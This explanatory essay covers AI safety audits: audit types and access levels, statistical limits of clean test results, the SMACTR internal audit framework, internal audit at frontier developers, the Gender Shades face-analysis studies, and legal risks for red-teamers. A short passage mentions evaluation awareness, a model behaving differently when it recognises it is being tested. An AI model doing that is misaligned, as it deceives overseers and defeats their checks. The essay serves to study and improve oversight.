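# Internal and external audits of AI safety: what they can establish and where they fall short

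## What an audit of an AI system is and what it can show

An audit of an AI system is a documented check of the system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against a stated standard. It ends in a finding that other people can rely on. Audits are needed because a company that trains a model knows far more about it than the customers, insurers and regulators who must decide whether to trust it, and earns money when they do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that the public is right to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework".

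### Three older kinds of audit

AI auditing is a young field. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces much of its method to financial audits, safety audits and social science tests for discrimination.

Financial auditing took its modern form in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Shareholders wanted a check on managers they could not watch. AI auditing has borrowed the use of an independent examiner and the division of work among management, internal auditors and external auditors. It may also have inherited a weakness. Michael Power, who studied the profession in the 1990s, called the financial audit a ritual of verification that mainly produces comfort, although auditors do look into possible fraud.

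Safety audits began in nineteenth-century Britain, where factories were dangerous and unions pressed for ways to hold employers to account. A safety auditor checks whether a business does what it says it does and what the law requires, using interviews as well as checklists. Most accidents in engineered systems start with a flawed requirement or a handling error rather than a broken part. An auditor who examines only the machine will therefore miss most of the causes, and Mökander draws the same lesson for AI.

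Social scientists use the word "audit" for a type of field experiment in which the researcher varies one characteristic of otherwise similar people and records how others treat them. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than similar ones with black-sounding names. People who test AI systems for bias use much the same method, varying the inputs and comparing the outputs, and they don't need the company's permission. Two "audits" of the same product can look very different partly because these testers often aim to expose an injustice, while hired auditors often aim to reassure.

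### The parts of an audit

Suppose a developer promises in a published safety policy that before each release its staff will test whether the new model helps people make biological weapons, and that a named officer will approve the results. An audit of that promise has an object (the company's release process), a standard (the policy) and evidence (test logs, the officer's approval, interviews with the testers). An auditor weighs the evidence and makes a finding on whether the company did what the policy requires. The audit also has a reader, perhaps a regulator or a business customer, who will act on the finding without seeing the logs.

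The same parts appear in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process. The standard an organisation is audited against can be a law or a contract, but it can also be the organisation's own policy, so a company that promises little can pass easily. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an imaginary developer whose only claim is that it thought about safety before release. An auditor could confirm that claim and the reader would learn almost nothing, which is why they want audits against outside standards too. ISO also expects auditors to work from samples, because their time and resources are finite, so even a careful auditor reads only some of the records.

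Evaluation, verification and certification are easily confused with auditing. An evaluation tests how a system behaves or what it can do, and is one source of evidence for an audit. It might find that a model gave dangerous help in 4 conversations out of 1,000, but someone must still decide how many are too many before that result supports a verdict. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, for instance that the developer really ran the 1,000 conversations. Certification is a formal statement by an independent party that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. It usually follows an audit, as *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) describes. Such a statement conveys assurance but carries no legal guarantee of its own, according to the international definition that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces.

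Authors use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" differently. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) reports that ISO standards reserve "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products, but ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's official vocabulary, includes products among the things that can be audited. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for checks of the technology and "assurance" for technology and process checks combined, partly because "audit" sounds punitive to its authors.

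### Who audits, and what they can see

In an internal, or first-party, audit, staff of the organisation that builds or deploys an AI system examine it themselves. They can often see more than outsiders can, but they answer to the people whose work they judge. In an external audit, people outside the organisation examine the system. The audit is second-party if they are the organisation's contractors or customers, and third-party if they are independent of it. One example of a second party, from *Outsider Oversight* (2022), is a public agency that checks a product for bias before buying it.

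An outsider hired by the developer is hard to classify. ISO/IEC counts a consultant who acts for the company and under its control as a first party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired outsider "external" and reserves "third-party" for people the company has not hired, including journalists and non-profits. *Outsider Oversight* notes that the work of journalists and academics is not conventionally treated as auditing at all. ISO's auditing guidelines list regulators as a third party, while the ISO/IEC vocabulary includes them among its examples of a second party. Because usage varies so much, readers can learn very little from the label "third-party audit" on a press release. They can learn more from who paid, who chose the questions and who could withhold the answers. Brundage and colleagues write that when outsiders do get confidential access, developers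 can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what is made public.

What an auditor can see is a separate matter from who the auditor is. There are three main kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. Most outside testers of AI models work this way.
- White-box access also opens the model's internal parameters and computations. Some testers get a halfway version, often called gray-box, which might include the model's written-out reasoning.
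- Organisational access covers documents, logs, code and training data, and interviews with staff.

A black-box tester can catch a model doing something wrong but cannot find out whether the officer in the example ever approved anything. That requires organisational access, which Brundage and colleagues say might include board minutes, incident reports, records of who used how much computing power, and even casual conversations with employees. Safety auditors have struggled for years to get such evidence because they depend on the cooperation of the business they examine. Mökander expects AI auditors to have the same problem, with intellectual property and privacy law as further obstacles. Because access varies so much, Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels, which are grades for how much confidence a finding deserves.

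### Tested, compliant, safe

At the end of the work, an auditor might want to tell the reader any of three things about the developer with the weapons policy:

- The model behaved acceptably in these tests.
- The company followed its stated process.
- The model is safe in use.

Readers of an AI audit mostly want to hear that the model is safe in use. Good test results and a well-kept process are evidence of that, but even together they do not establish it. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor set out to check.

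A company can pass an audit of its process by faithfully following a poor procedure. If the policy requires tests only in English, the logs and approval can be in order even though nobody has learned how the model answers in Arabic. Mökander notes that audits in food production have reduced the number of incidents but not eliminated them, and that a safety audit that turns into box-ticking can raise the risk by making people feel safe.

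Tests also fall short because they usually examine a model, while people use a product in which the model is one part among search tools, filters, other software and human habits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) illustrates the danger with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had put updated control software into service without adequate review, and pilots had no training in how to counter the errors it could produce. The fault lay in how software, aircraft and crew worked together. Aviation auditors therefore work under three conditions: the auditor is independent, the process is traceable to a standard, and the evidence comes from the same level as the possible fault, so a possible fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system. AI practice is far from meeting the last condition.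 The paper cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and 3% examined the full system.

Audit findings can also go out of date, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the assessment may mislead within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds.

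### What 3,000 clean tests leave open

Suppose none of these problems arises, so the auditor tests the complete product, the product never changes, and every test is an independent random draw from real use. The auditor runs *n* tests and sees no failure.

Let *p* be the true rate of failure. The chance that the product passes one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would be a piece of luck with only a 5% chance:

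(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. Doctors have known the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons reporting complication rates of zero use it for series of more than 30 patients.

With 3,000 clean tests the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000. Now give the product 100 million uses a day. The expected number of failures is the rate times the number of uses, so the clean record is compatible with up to 100,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero; the tests cannot tell. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the auditor would need 300 million tests without a failure. (Some statisticians choose a stricter convention. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in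 *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, divide the 5% between an upper and a lower bound, which turns 3/*n* into about 3.7/*n* and the 100,000 into about 123,000.)

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that tests are still useful despite these limits, because a model that fails once in 100 times has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. A test that finds no failures is therefore good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones, which can still be catastrophic.

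The bound also holds only if the tests are independent and come from real use, and AI tests often meet neither condition. Test writers tend to produce families of prompts by rewording a template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. In one of Kaur's examples, with families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 tests then provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the 100,000 possible failures a day become about 340,000. The adjustment is rough, but it goes in the right direction. Repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent tests either. For Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled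 five responses to each prompt, and one of the four prompts produced problem responses in about half of its samples.

Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. By two measures of wording and meaning, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This difference doesn't necessarily make the model look safer than it is, since hostile prompts may well be harder to handle than ordinary questions. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble them. But without an argument that connects the tests to real use, finding no failures in testing places no limit on failures in use, because they could all occur in a kind of conversation that the test writers never thought of.

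Two further conditions are easy to overlook. First, somebody has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harms before they accept a report of zero. An AI developer that leaves the scoring to another model should expect the same question. Second, the model must behave under test as it does elsewhere, and it may not if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

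A single red-team campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In a campaign, skilled people attack the model and adapt each attempt to the last. Because the attempts depend on one another, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, so a campaign that fails to break the model shifts the odds ninefold towards "safe". A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds ninefold towards a failure rate of one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. To measure how often a campaign breaks unsafe models, an auditor has to run it against a model known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models, but almost none report how often the attack succeeds on them.

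## Internal audit before launch: the framework from Google and the Partnership on AI

External auditors usually begin testing an AI product after its release and see only its outputs, while the developer's own staff can begin much earlier. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, describes how an internal audit might run from the first product request to the decision to launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The ninth, Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Google.

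### The case for starting inside

An audit during development can lead a company to change the product before launch rather than repair it afterward. Internal auditors can also examine material that companies normally keep from outsiders as trade secrets, including training data and earlier versions of the model. They can use this material to trace a bad result to its cause, such as a gap in the data.

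Internal auditors are also close to the people who decide whether to launch a product. Raji and colleagues write that an audit can inform a decision to abandon a product whose risks outweigh its benefits. But they leave the power to stop a launch with the company's leaders, so the audit's value depends on whether those leaders are willing to listen.

A system can work reliably and still do harm, much as a power plant can run without a fault while it pollutes, so ordinary quality control doesn't establish whether a system is harmful. Because there is no agreed outside standard, auditors using the framework check a product against the company's own AI principles. At least 63 initiatives had produced such statements by then, and critics complained that they were vague and held nobody to account. The framework is meant to make the principles usable by having auditors ask how a product could violate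 each one and then look for those failures.

Much of the method comes from older industries. American law requires medical-device makers to document how they design, review and test a device, and they keep the evidence in a design history file. AI developers work faster and write down less, so an auditor may find no stated requirement to check a model against. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" acknowledges that its audit process is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" but argues that the delay is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

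### Five stages and a smile detector

The worked example concerns an invented consultancy, Company X, whose principles cover transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. A client called Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc. wants photo booths whose cameras fire when the customer smiles. Company X audits the smile detector in five stages, whose initials give the framework its name, SMACTR. ("Artifact" is the authors' word for a document that the audit uses or produces.)

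| Stage | Main documents and who writes them | Decision they feed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product team: product requirements, statement of principles. Auditors: ethical review of the intended use, social impact assessment | Which harms to look for |
| Mapping | Auditors, with help from engineers: map of the people involved, interview notes, overview of the system, first failure analysis | Which risks to test first |
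| Artifact collection | Product team: model card, datasheet. Auditors: checklist of the documents that exist | Whether the audit can go ahead |
| Testing | Auditors: test results, chart of ranked risks | Which principles the product endangers |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers together: plan for fixing the problems. Auditors: final risk analysis, summary report | Whether to launch, change or abandon the product |

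During scoping, the auditors barely interact with the system. They ask who will use it, whom it might affect and how similar products have fared, and an internal ethics board whose members have a range of backgrounds reviews the answers. The photo booth looks harmless at this point, since the worst outcome seems to be that it annoys some customers or doesn't work for them.

In the mapping stage, the auditors interview the people who are building the product. Each engineer may have made a sensible choice about data or design without knowing how it would combine with everyone else's. Here the auditors notice that, because of its design, the booth will fail more often for people whose faces express pleasure differently, including some autistic people and people from cultures with other norms about smiling.

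The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that engineers in aviation, chemicals and medical devices use to find foreseeable faults. They list the ways a product could fail, with the cause and effect of each, and rate how severe the effect would be and how often the failure might occur. A Northwestern University textbook chapter, *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, applies the method to a baby monitor. A manufacturing defect might break the plastic housing and leave sharp edges or small pieces. The chapter gives this failure 3 for severity and 1 for frequency, a combined score of 3, and recommends inspecting the housing before packaging.

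Raji and colleagues knew of no one who had used FMEA to examine ethical risks in large AI products. They rate risks as high, middle or low, but the logic is easier to see with numbers. Suppose Company X scores severity and frequency from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A camera that often fails to detect customers' faint smiles might get 2 for severity and 4 for frequency, for a score of 8. A leak of every stored photograph might get 5 and 1, for a score of 5. The leak is more severe but ranks lower because it is rare, so a team that works strictly down the list would address it second or not at all.

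Next, the auditors collect the documentation. A model card describes a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. It is a forerunner of the system cards that developers now publish with their models. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains and how it was collected. If either document is missing, the auditors can draft it themselves or require the product team to write it.

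The smile detector's model card lists the risk that people will treat a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet describes CelebA, the public collection of celebrity photographs used to train the detector. The gender split is fairly balanced, at 58% women, but 78% of the people are 45 or younger, and the split by skin tone is 86 to 14. Company X therefore has good reason, even before testing, to expect uneven performance across ages and skin tones.

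In the testing stage, the auditors give the detector pictures designed to fool it. In the example, it performs worse for some under-represented groups, which endangers the fairness principle. It also handles images of faces, which are biometric data, so privacy is at risk. The auditors then rank the risks. They take severity from the earlier interviews and impact assessment, and likelihood from how often each failure appeared in the tests. These likelihood estimates are unreliable, because pictures made to fool the detector are not a representative sample of real use.

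At the reflection stage, the auditors and engineers agree on what to change. They might retrain the detector on more varied photographs, and treat a smile as a good pose for a picture rather than as evidence of a feeling. They could also keep the automatic trigger off until the customer gives permission on the screen, and tell customers how the booth stores their images. With those changes, Company X could approve the product. The auditors file the evidence in an algorithmic design history file so that later readers can see who decided what.

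Company X's other imaginary client wants software that screens reports of child abuse. A missed case could end in a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" suggests that the audit might lead the company to stall or cancel the project.

Both clients are fictional, so the example shows how an audit would run but doesn't provide evidence that the method works. It also doesn't specify how similar the detector's performance must be across groups before the company may launch. Raji and colleagues raise this problem, noting that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and they hope that AI ethics can develop something similar. Until it does, Company X can document its audit thoroughly and still have no set standard for passing, so its managers can choose one that lets them launch on schedule.

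### Auditors who work for the company

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* acknowledges that internal auditors "share an organizational interest with the target of the audit". It warns that audits could become exercises in managing the company's reputation, and asks auditors to be mindful of their own biases and the company's. It also asks them to follow a fixed procedure and leave documents that outsiders can examine later. These documents are a stronger safeguard than self-awareness, which does little to help an employee whose boss wants to launch the product.

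Large companies in other industries address this problem with an internal audit function, a team that evaluates the company's risk management, is independent of senior management, and reports directly to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, set up such teams too. The team that audits the smile detector might not meet this narrower definition of internal audit, since Raji and colleagues do not require it to report to the board.

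Schuett builds on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. At the developer with the biological weapons policy, the first line is the people who build and release the model. The second line is the specialists who advise and challenge them, and would normally include a safety team that runs the weapons tests. Internal audit is the third line, and checks whether the tests were sound and whether the responsible officer actually approved the results.

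This division explains why the audit function has to be separate from the safety team, even if everyone on that team is sincere. People who designed a test are poorly placed to judge it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to recruitment. Auditors who come from technical or safety teams may have to check controls they recently helped design, so the paper recommends a cooling-off period first. It also recommends keeping auditors' incentives unconnected to model releases.

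Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can tell them how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit can tell them how much to trust that assessment. Schuett cites the OpenAI board as an example of what may happen without independent information. It dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld important facts. Schuett admits it is hard to tell whether an audit function would have changed anything.

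Researchers at AI companies often evaluate the models they are building, and may play down a worrying result without quite realizing it. A developer may also have promised to pause if its safeguards prove inadequate, but a pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Internal auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company took its promise seriously. Schuett adds that they could receive reports from whistleblowers, who might trust them more than they trust management.

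Internal auditors who are formally independent can still lack independence in practice because, as Schuett acknowledges, senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. Another difficulty is that few people know both auditing and AI. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to invest in it. When Schuett searched public information, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, so nobody could study its effect there.

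Gomez and colleagues describe what an internal audit might look like. Its auditors would examine the model, the technical systems around it and the company's decision-making, since good results in one area can hide problems in another. The credit agency Equifax, for instance, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had left known weaknesses unpatched. An annual audit of decision-making might be enough because reporting lines change slowly. Findings about models become outdated much sooner because major releases arrive about every 110 days, according to a figure Gomez and colleagues cite. They prefer a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists and keep the most sensitive material in-house. Using outside specialists also makes the work look more independent, although someone must then decide who is responsible for each finding.

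### What frontier developers have put in writing

European rules now also encourage internal assurance. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, quotes the relevant measure. Signatories must make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the company's processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. Gomez and colleagues note that the Code lets companies decide how to organise and staff this work.

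The company policies in the institute's 2025 comparison contained little of this. Anthropic's policy called for audits of its security programme, with the findings going to management, and for outside reviews about once a year of whether the company followed its procedures. OpenAI promised independent security audits for its more capable models. Google DeepMind mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard. Meta and xAI did not mention audits at all, and the institute found no safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A security audit can establish whether thieves could steal a model, but not whether the company should have released it.

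Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for a larger group of companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven got zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The median for risk governance overall was 20%, but a company that copied the best commitment any of its rivals had made on each criterion would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be easier to improve than risk analysis because other industries have already worked out how to do it. Their scores measure written commitments, so a company may have auditors it doesn't mention or promise audits it doesn't carry out.

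Some of those policies have since changed. Anthropic's had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, according to *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*. But in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute still urged Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and appoint an executive risk officer. It also asked OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises whether safeguards are sufficient for a release.

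OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European law, describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of its risk management. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months and to present important changes to a board committee. The people who may propose changes include the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the heads of two safety teams, but the document does not name an internal audit function. In the Three Lines Model, legal and compliance staff ordinarily belong to the second line, whose work internal auditors are supposed to check. For European purposes, the document is a public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework, and the full version may assign responsibility for internal audit.

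## External audit without permission: the Gender Shades studies of face analysis

Outsiders can audit a product without its maker's cooperation if they can use it as customers do. In the spring of 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. They reported in *Gender Shades* (2018) that the programs almost never misjudged lighter-skinned men, but that two of the three misjudged more than a third of darker-skinned women. The project grew out of Buolamwini's struggles with face detection software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Gebru was not strictly an outsider to Microsoft, which sold one of the programs, because she worked at Microsoft Research when the study appeared.

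### A test set of 1,270 politicians

Researchers usually test a face analysis program on a benchmark, a collection of photographs for which they know the right answers. The existing benchmarks contained mostly lighter-skinned people. The US government developed one of them, IJB-A, to be geographically diverse, yet 79.6% of the people in it had lighter skin. Only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a program could be wrong about most of them and still get a good score.

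Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations near either end of the range of human skin colour. Three people, including both authors, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decisions on skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The study counts types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades. They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance. The programs classified faces only as "male" or "female", so the labels used the same two categories, and the study could not examine how the programs treat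 transgender people.

The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Their error rates were:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

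The companies could have advertised the accuracy in the bottom row, 88% to 94%. But darker-skinned women, who made up about a fifth of the benchmark, accounted for more than 60% of each program's mistakes.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether image quality caused the difference, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked separately at the 437 South African politicians, whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and who had a wide range of skin types. In this group, Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Image quality therefore can't explain the whole gap. Skin colour may not be the direct cause either. The training data may have lacked certain face shapes, or certain ways of presenting as a woman, that are more common among people with darker skin.

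### What the answers could and could not reveal

Black-box access was enough for this audit because each portrait had a known answer, at least within the two categories that the companies used, so nobody had to argue about whether an output was acceptable. Sending the program another photograph was also cheap, and the gap in error rates was wide enough for a small sample to reveal. IBM's program misjudged about 94 of the benchmark's roughly 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on about 385 lighter-skinned men. By the 3/*n* rule, its true error rate for such men could still have been as high as 0.8%, but that is far below its 20.8% error rate for darker-skinned women.

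An outsider could not tell from the answers why the programs failed. None of the companies said what training data it had used. Each had also chosen a threshold, the internal score at which the program's answer changes from "female" to "male", and customers could not see the score or change the threshold. A different threshold would have produced a different mix of errors. IBM's program did report a confidence score for each answer, and these scores were lowest for darker-skinned women.

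Buolamwini and Gebru also did not examine any finished product that used the programs. They expected worse results on everyday photographs than on official portraits, where people face the camera in decent light. They did not test face recognition either, which tries to identify a person. Police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams after a recognition system misidentified him. An auditor trying to understand such a case would need to know what the police did with the match, which a test on portraits cannot show.

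### The second test, and the question of cause

The companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before the public did. Security researchers give software makers similar notice so that the makers can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three companies' current programs and those of Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each program's error rates for its worst-served and best-served groups.

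| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the first study had released new versions. IBM released its version first, after 66 days, but it still misclassified 17% of darker-skinned women. The other two companies took about 190 days and nearly closed the gap between groups. Overall error rates also fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies treated the groups more equally without losing overall accuracy.

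Amazon and Kairos make a poor control group for measuring the effect of naming companies. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can draw no conclusion about the two companies' rate of progress. The companies also weren't chosen at random. The second study included Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. Both could also read "Gender Shades" as soon as it appeared, so comparing them with the named companies can't show what would have happened without the study. To isolate the effect of naming companies, researchers would have to test all five beforehand and then pick at random which ones to name.

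IBM and Microsoft both referred to "Gender Shades" when they announced their updates, which is better evidence of its influence. Error rates also fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the study had highlighted, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the programs already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men and had little room to improve there. The study seems very likely to have hastened the fixes at IBM and Microsoft, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

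The fixes may also have been narrow. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the benchmark to any company, but the published paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild it and tune a program to it. IBM tested its new version on a replica and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, against the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was more than 99% confident. To make its program fairer, IBM also assembled a more varied set of faces from photographs on Flickr, but this created a privacy problem because Flickr's users had never agreed to help train face recognition.

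Progress on guessing gender did not mean that face recognition worked equally well for everyone. According to *Outsider Oversight*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and "Gender Shades" helped change that. In 2019 the institute reported that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

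After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, the major American companies in the two studies promised, to varying degrees, to stop selling face recognition to police. IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender classifier in 2023. These decisions came amid mass protests and growing opposition to the technology, so the studies explain them only in part. The Algorithmic Justice League has since stopped distributing the portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them. Other researchers can study the programs' original answers but can no longer get the test from its makers.

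### Which audits led to consequences

Few academic audits have had as visible an effect as Gender Shades. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with the work of journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. It was often unclear what the academic studies had achieved, and many of the researchers had asked for little. The word "bias" appeared in 32.5% of the abstracts of studies that tested a product, model or algorithm, but "accountability" in only 14%.

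Journalists had the most impact. Birhane and colleagues link investigations by ProPublica and The Markup to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice made Facebook stop using a tool for targeting housing advertisements. They also link such reporting to the end of an algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients when allocating donated livers. Campaigners often went to court. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an injunction that stopped an algorithm from cutting benefits for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho.

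Audits that companies commissioned seem to have achieved less, though consultants publish too little to be sure. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA and set the scope of the audit. HireVue later stopped analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that the type of auditor and the timing of an audit matter less than the audit's goals, design and how the auditor communicates the results. Audits did better when they named a target and made specific demands. In the cases above, a court or a government agency could also force the company or the state to act. An auditor without that backing may have to rely on embarrassment, which works best on a company with competitors and a reputation to protect.

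This evidence is tilted in favor of outside audits. Birhane and colleagues searched broadly for academic papers, but for journalism they examined two of the most prominent outlets, and an ordinary newspaper investigation may achieve far less. Deborah Raji is also an author of "Actionable Auditing", "Outsider Oversight" and "AI auditing", so much of the case for outside audits comes from people who carry them out or campaign for them.

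Auditors may still need to check a company after it promises to change. "Outsider Oversight" notes that repeated audits found Facebook still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

### The legal risks of testing uninvited

Buolamwini and Gebru used the three programs much as a paying developer would, which kept their legal risk fairly low. Other auditors have had more legal trouble. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it.

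If a researcher breaks a company's terms of service, the contract that every user accepts, the company can close the researcher's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes two American laws that add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they were allowed. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are crimes. It is unsettled how the hacking law applies to someone who only types a cleverly worded prompt, but OpenAI has already accused *The New York Times* of hacking because of research the newspaper did on OpenAI's model for a copyright lawsuit.

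Testers of generative AI face more risk than Buolamwini and Gebru did, because a safety test often requires getting the model to do something the terms forbid, such as writing hate speech. Longpre and colleagues examined the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others, and found that the companies prohibited much of this work. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, had shown that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted material, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without explanation. Midjourney's terms warned users that if their copyright infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

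No one knows how many audits such threats have prevented. Longpre and coauthors relied on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, and they point out that this leaves out everyone who was too worried to start an audit.

### Proposals for protection

"Outsider Oversight" compares 13 kinds of audit and inspection in other industries, from nursing homes to organic food, and finds that all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information. It proposes an oversight board for AI that would vet auditors and could arrange their access to companies' systems. Professional standards would set out when auditors are safe from lawsuits, and an auditor who sold a company's secrets could lose accreditation. The board, or a regulator, might also choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund. There is good evidence for that last idea. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental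 auditors reported more accurately when paid from a central pool than when paid by the firm they were inspecting.

Longpre and colleagues ask for something that companies could do without waiting for a new institution. They want each company to make two promises to people who study its models in good faith:

- A legal safe harbour, under which the company won't sue them.
- A technical safe harbour, under which it won't penalise their accounts, and will restore any that it suspends by mistake.

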